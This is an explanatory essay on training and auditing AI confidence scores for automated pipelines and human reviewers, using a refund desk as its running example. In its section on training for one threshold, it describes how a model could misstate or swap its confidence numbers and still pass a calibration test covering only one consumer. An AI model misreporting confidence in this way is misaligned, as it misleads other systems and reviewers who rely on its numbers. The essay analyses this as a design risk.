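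Their forecaster receives each outcome before it makes the next forecast, while a refund model in use usually gets no feedback on whether it was right. A separate recalibration step that receives audit results is closer to the forecaster's situation. Still, the result weakens the case for tailoring confidence to one consumer, at least for yes-or-no questions, since much of the benefit is available without doing so.

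### Training for one threshold

A developer could go further and reward a model only for decisions at the threshold its pipeline uses. If the threshold is 0.95, an answer that passes it earns q − 0.95 on average, where q is the probability that the answer is correct, and an answer that falls below it earns nothing.

A pipeline with a threshold above 0.94 should reject an answer that has a 93% chance of being right. The model can have the answer rejected by stating a confidence of either 0.94 or 0.10. Both receive a reward of exactly zero, so training doesn't favor either. But if a second consumer with a threshold of 0.50 uses the same number, a stated 0.10 makes it discard an answer whose expected value to it is 0.43.

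Decision calibration doesn't prevent this if the test covers only the first consumer. Suppose half the blocked answers have a 93% chance of being right and half have a 33% chance, but the model swaps the two numbers when stating its confidence. Its average confidence still matches the 63% accuracy, and the first consumer still blocks all of these answers, so the model passes. Another consumer with a threshold of 80% would act on the half with a 33% chance of being right.

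Even a pipeline with only one consumer rarely has only one threshold. The refund desk's threshold depends on the price of the product and on the desk's reviewers. A model trained for a threshold of 0.95 might work well until the shop starts selling expensive products, such as sofas, that need a different one.

The averaged-threshold reward avoids the problem, but only weakly if a developer puts most of the weight on one threshold. If 90% of the weight is on 0.95 and the other 10% is spread evenly from 0 to 1, stating 0.10 for the 93% answer lowers the model's average reward by about 0.034. That incentive is weak compared with the reward for correct decisions at 0.95, so someone would still have to audit the lower numbers before another consumer used them.

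### Training with a simulated reader

A developer can't write down a person's threshold for accepting an answer. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a second language model to stand in for the person. A speaker model answered trivia questions, and this simulated listener judged whether to accept each answer. Training taught the speaker to prefer responses that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The method covers tone and detail as well as explicit statements of confidence.

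The gains carried over to people. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had human annotators accept or reject the models' answers to trivia questions. After training, the annotators accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and as many right answers as before, so the training hadn't simply made the model sound doubtful about everything. The trained model hedged more when it was unsure, said more often that it didn't know, and used details and an authoritative tone when it was right.

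But the refund gate cannot detect a tone that helps people. People also still accepted about 53 wrong answers for every 100 they had accepted before, and those errors may be harder to catch if the trained model sounds authoritative when it is wrong.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as calibrated for a particular reader if the probabilities the reader forms from it are calibrated. If a model writes "I'm fairly sure" before claims that are right 75% of the time, its text is calibrated for a reader who takes the phrase to mean 75% but overconfident for one who takes it to mean 90%.

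The training began with Llama 2 7B writing many paragraphs on the same question. Another model merged these into a summary that stated confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared, and Llama learned to write such summaries itself. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a simulated reader extracted the possible answers to a related question from each paragraph and gave each answer a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is a proper scoring rule applied to the reader's beliefs after reading.

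The trained model was much better calibrated than a version trained only for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. Tests with simulated readers showed the same improvement on science questions, and an automated check of individual claims showed it in biographies, which the model hadn't been trained to write. The model could also give each claim in a paragraph its own confidence level, which a single confidence field doesn't allow.

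In their test, Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. But a refund reviewer has the customer's photo and years of experience, and may combine them badly with even a well-calibrated text.

A confidence gate also fits this definition, as a reader that copies the number from a field. A reply is therefore calibrated for the gate whenever the number is calibrated. On this view, training for people and training for machines use the same kind of reward but differ in how the reader turns the text into the number that is scored.

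The reader can also be another language model. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), models working together on a maze task exchanged stated probabilities. They succeeded more often after the researchers recalibrated those probabilities to correct for each model's own bias. Recalibrating at the handoff is an easy first thing to try because it didn't require retraining the sender.

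### Confidence designed for people and for software

Devic and colleagues argue that confidence researchers have neglected the people their work is meant to help. They reviewed 40 methods whose stated purpose is to improve users' decisions. Of the 22 test sets these methods used at least twice, 15 were multiple choice, only one deliberately included questions with no single right answer, and none involved a decision with serious consequences. Devic and colleagues want studies that compare people given advice with a confidence estimate, people given the same advice without one, and people given no advice.

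Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, start from the opposite need. Their model sorts incoming documents for a single organisation, such as a public legal office that must decide how urgent a court communication is and which unit should handle it. The model gives a probability for each permitted answer, including "none of these", and writes no text. Training combines the logarithmic score with squared-error scores. Decisions with confidence below a threshold go to a person.

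Because the model outputs probabilities, the next step can account for uncertainty. Suppose the office's rules make any communication with an injunction at least level 3 in urgency, and the model assigns a 70% probability to an injunction. The code can then calculate that the probability of urgency level 3 or higher is at least 70%, instead of treating the injunction as certain.

In a first run on real legal documents, the model agreed with an existing language-model classifier on 91.2% of test cases, with an ECE of 0.011. A much simpler word-count method agreed on 90.2%, with an ECE of 0.053. The labels came from the existing classifier, so these figures measure how well the model predicts that classifier's verdicts, and an error made by both would count as a success. The effect of calibration also depended on the question type and the data. A temperature fitted on invented documents reduced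 ECE from 0.188 to 0.033 on multiple-choice questions, but raised it from 0.012 to 0.030 on yes-or-no questions and made the probabilities worse on public data.

These two programmes conflict less than they seem to. Devic and colleagues exclude fully autonomous agents from their claims and accept that ECE and Brier scores may already be useful for selective prediction. Their criticism of multiple-choice tests also applies less to a gate, which often chooses from a fixed list. But their call for realistic tests applies to both programmes, because scores on trivia questions are no more useful for an automated refund desk than for a doctor.

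Confidence is easier to test on software than on people. Burleigh could try out thresholds by replaying stored decisions, while a study of reviewers needs new people for each design. Researchers who mean to help people could therefore easily end up with confidence that suits machines. Pipelines that escalate decisions to reviewers need confidence that suits both machines and people.

### Separate channels and their risks

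As a compromise, software and people could each get their own confidence signal, but the two signals may disagree. Rafe and Das measured the same models' confidence on 2,000 workflow decisions in two ways, using the probabilities the models stated and the token probability of each option.

| Model and signal | Accuracy | ECE | Share accepted at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 74.1% | 0.106 | 12% |
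| Gemma-4-31B, token probability | 74.2% | 0.244 | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stated | 72.5% | 0.126 | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, token probability | 73.3% | 0.061 | 42% |

(The last column is optimistic, because it uses the best threshold for the same decisions.)

Gemma chose the same option for nearly every decision whether the choice was read from its stated confidence or its token probabilities, but the confidence levels were very different. On 78% of the decisions, it gave its top option a token probability of at least 0.999. If a gate acted on token probability while a reviewer saw stated confidence, the reviewer could see a doubtful recommendation that the gate handles as settled. Neither signal is the obvious one to trust, since token probability had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence for Gemma but a lower one for Qwen.

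Training the number that the gate reads separately from phrases like "I'm fairly sure" could widen the gap between them, because a reward for the number doesn't keep the phrases accurate, and a simulated listener's reward for the phrases doesn't improve the number. If a customer complains about a refund, the shop may have to explain why its records show different levels of certainty about it.

It is safer to train the model to give a single probability that every threshold can use, and have code turn it into words. The code could, for example, show "very likely" for anything from 0.90 to 0.98. The conversion can't be reversed, because nobody can recover 0.97 from "very likely". The phrase's accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If it covers 300 decisions at 0.97 and 100 at 0.91, and those probabilities are accurate, 95.5% of the decisions will be right. If the proportions are reversed,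 92.5% will be right, even though the model and the code are the same.

The model still has to supply the reasons, since code can't derive "the delivery date is missing" from a confidence score of 0.70. These reasons can contradict the score, but code can catch some of the contradictions, for example by routing a request to review when the stated confidence is 0.97 but the list of missing facts isn't empty.

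The number the gate uses and the words people read then both need an audit, but the usual audit, a random check of paid refunds, tests only the number. People mostly see the words in escalated cases, where the reviewer's own verdict is recorded as the right answer. If a tired reviewer approves a bad refund because of the words "very likely", the record will show that the phrase was accurate. The shop can test for this by hiding the model's wording and proposed decision from reviewers in a random share of cases, and comparing approval rates with and without them.
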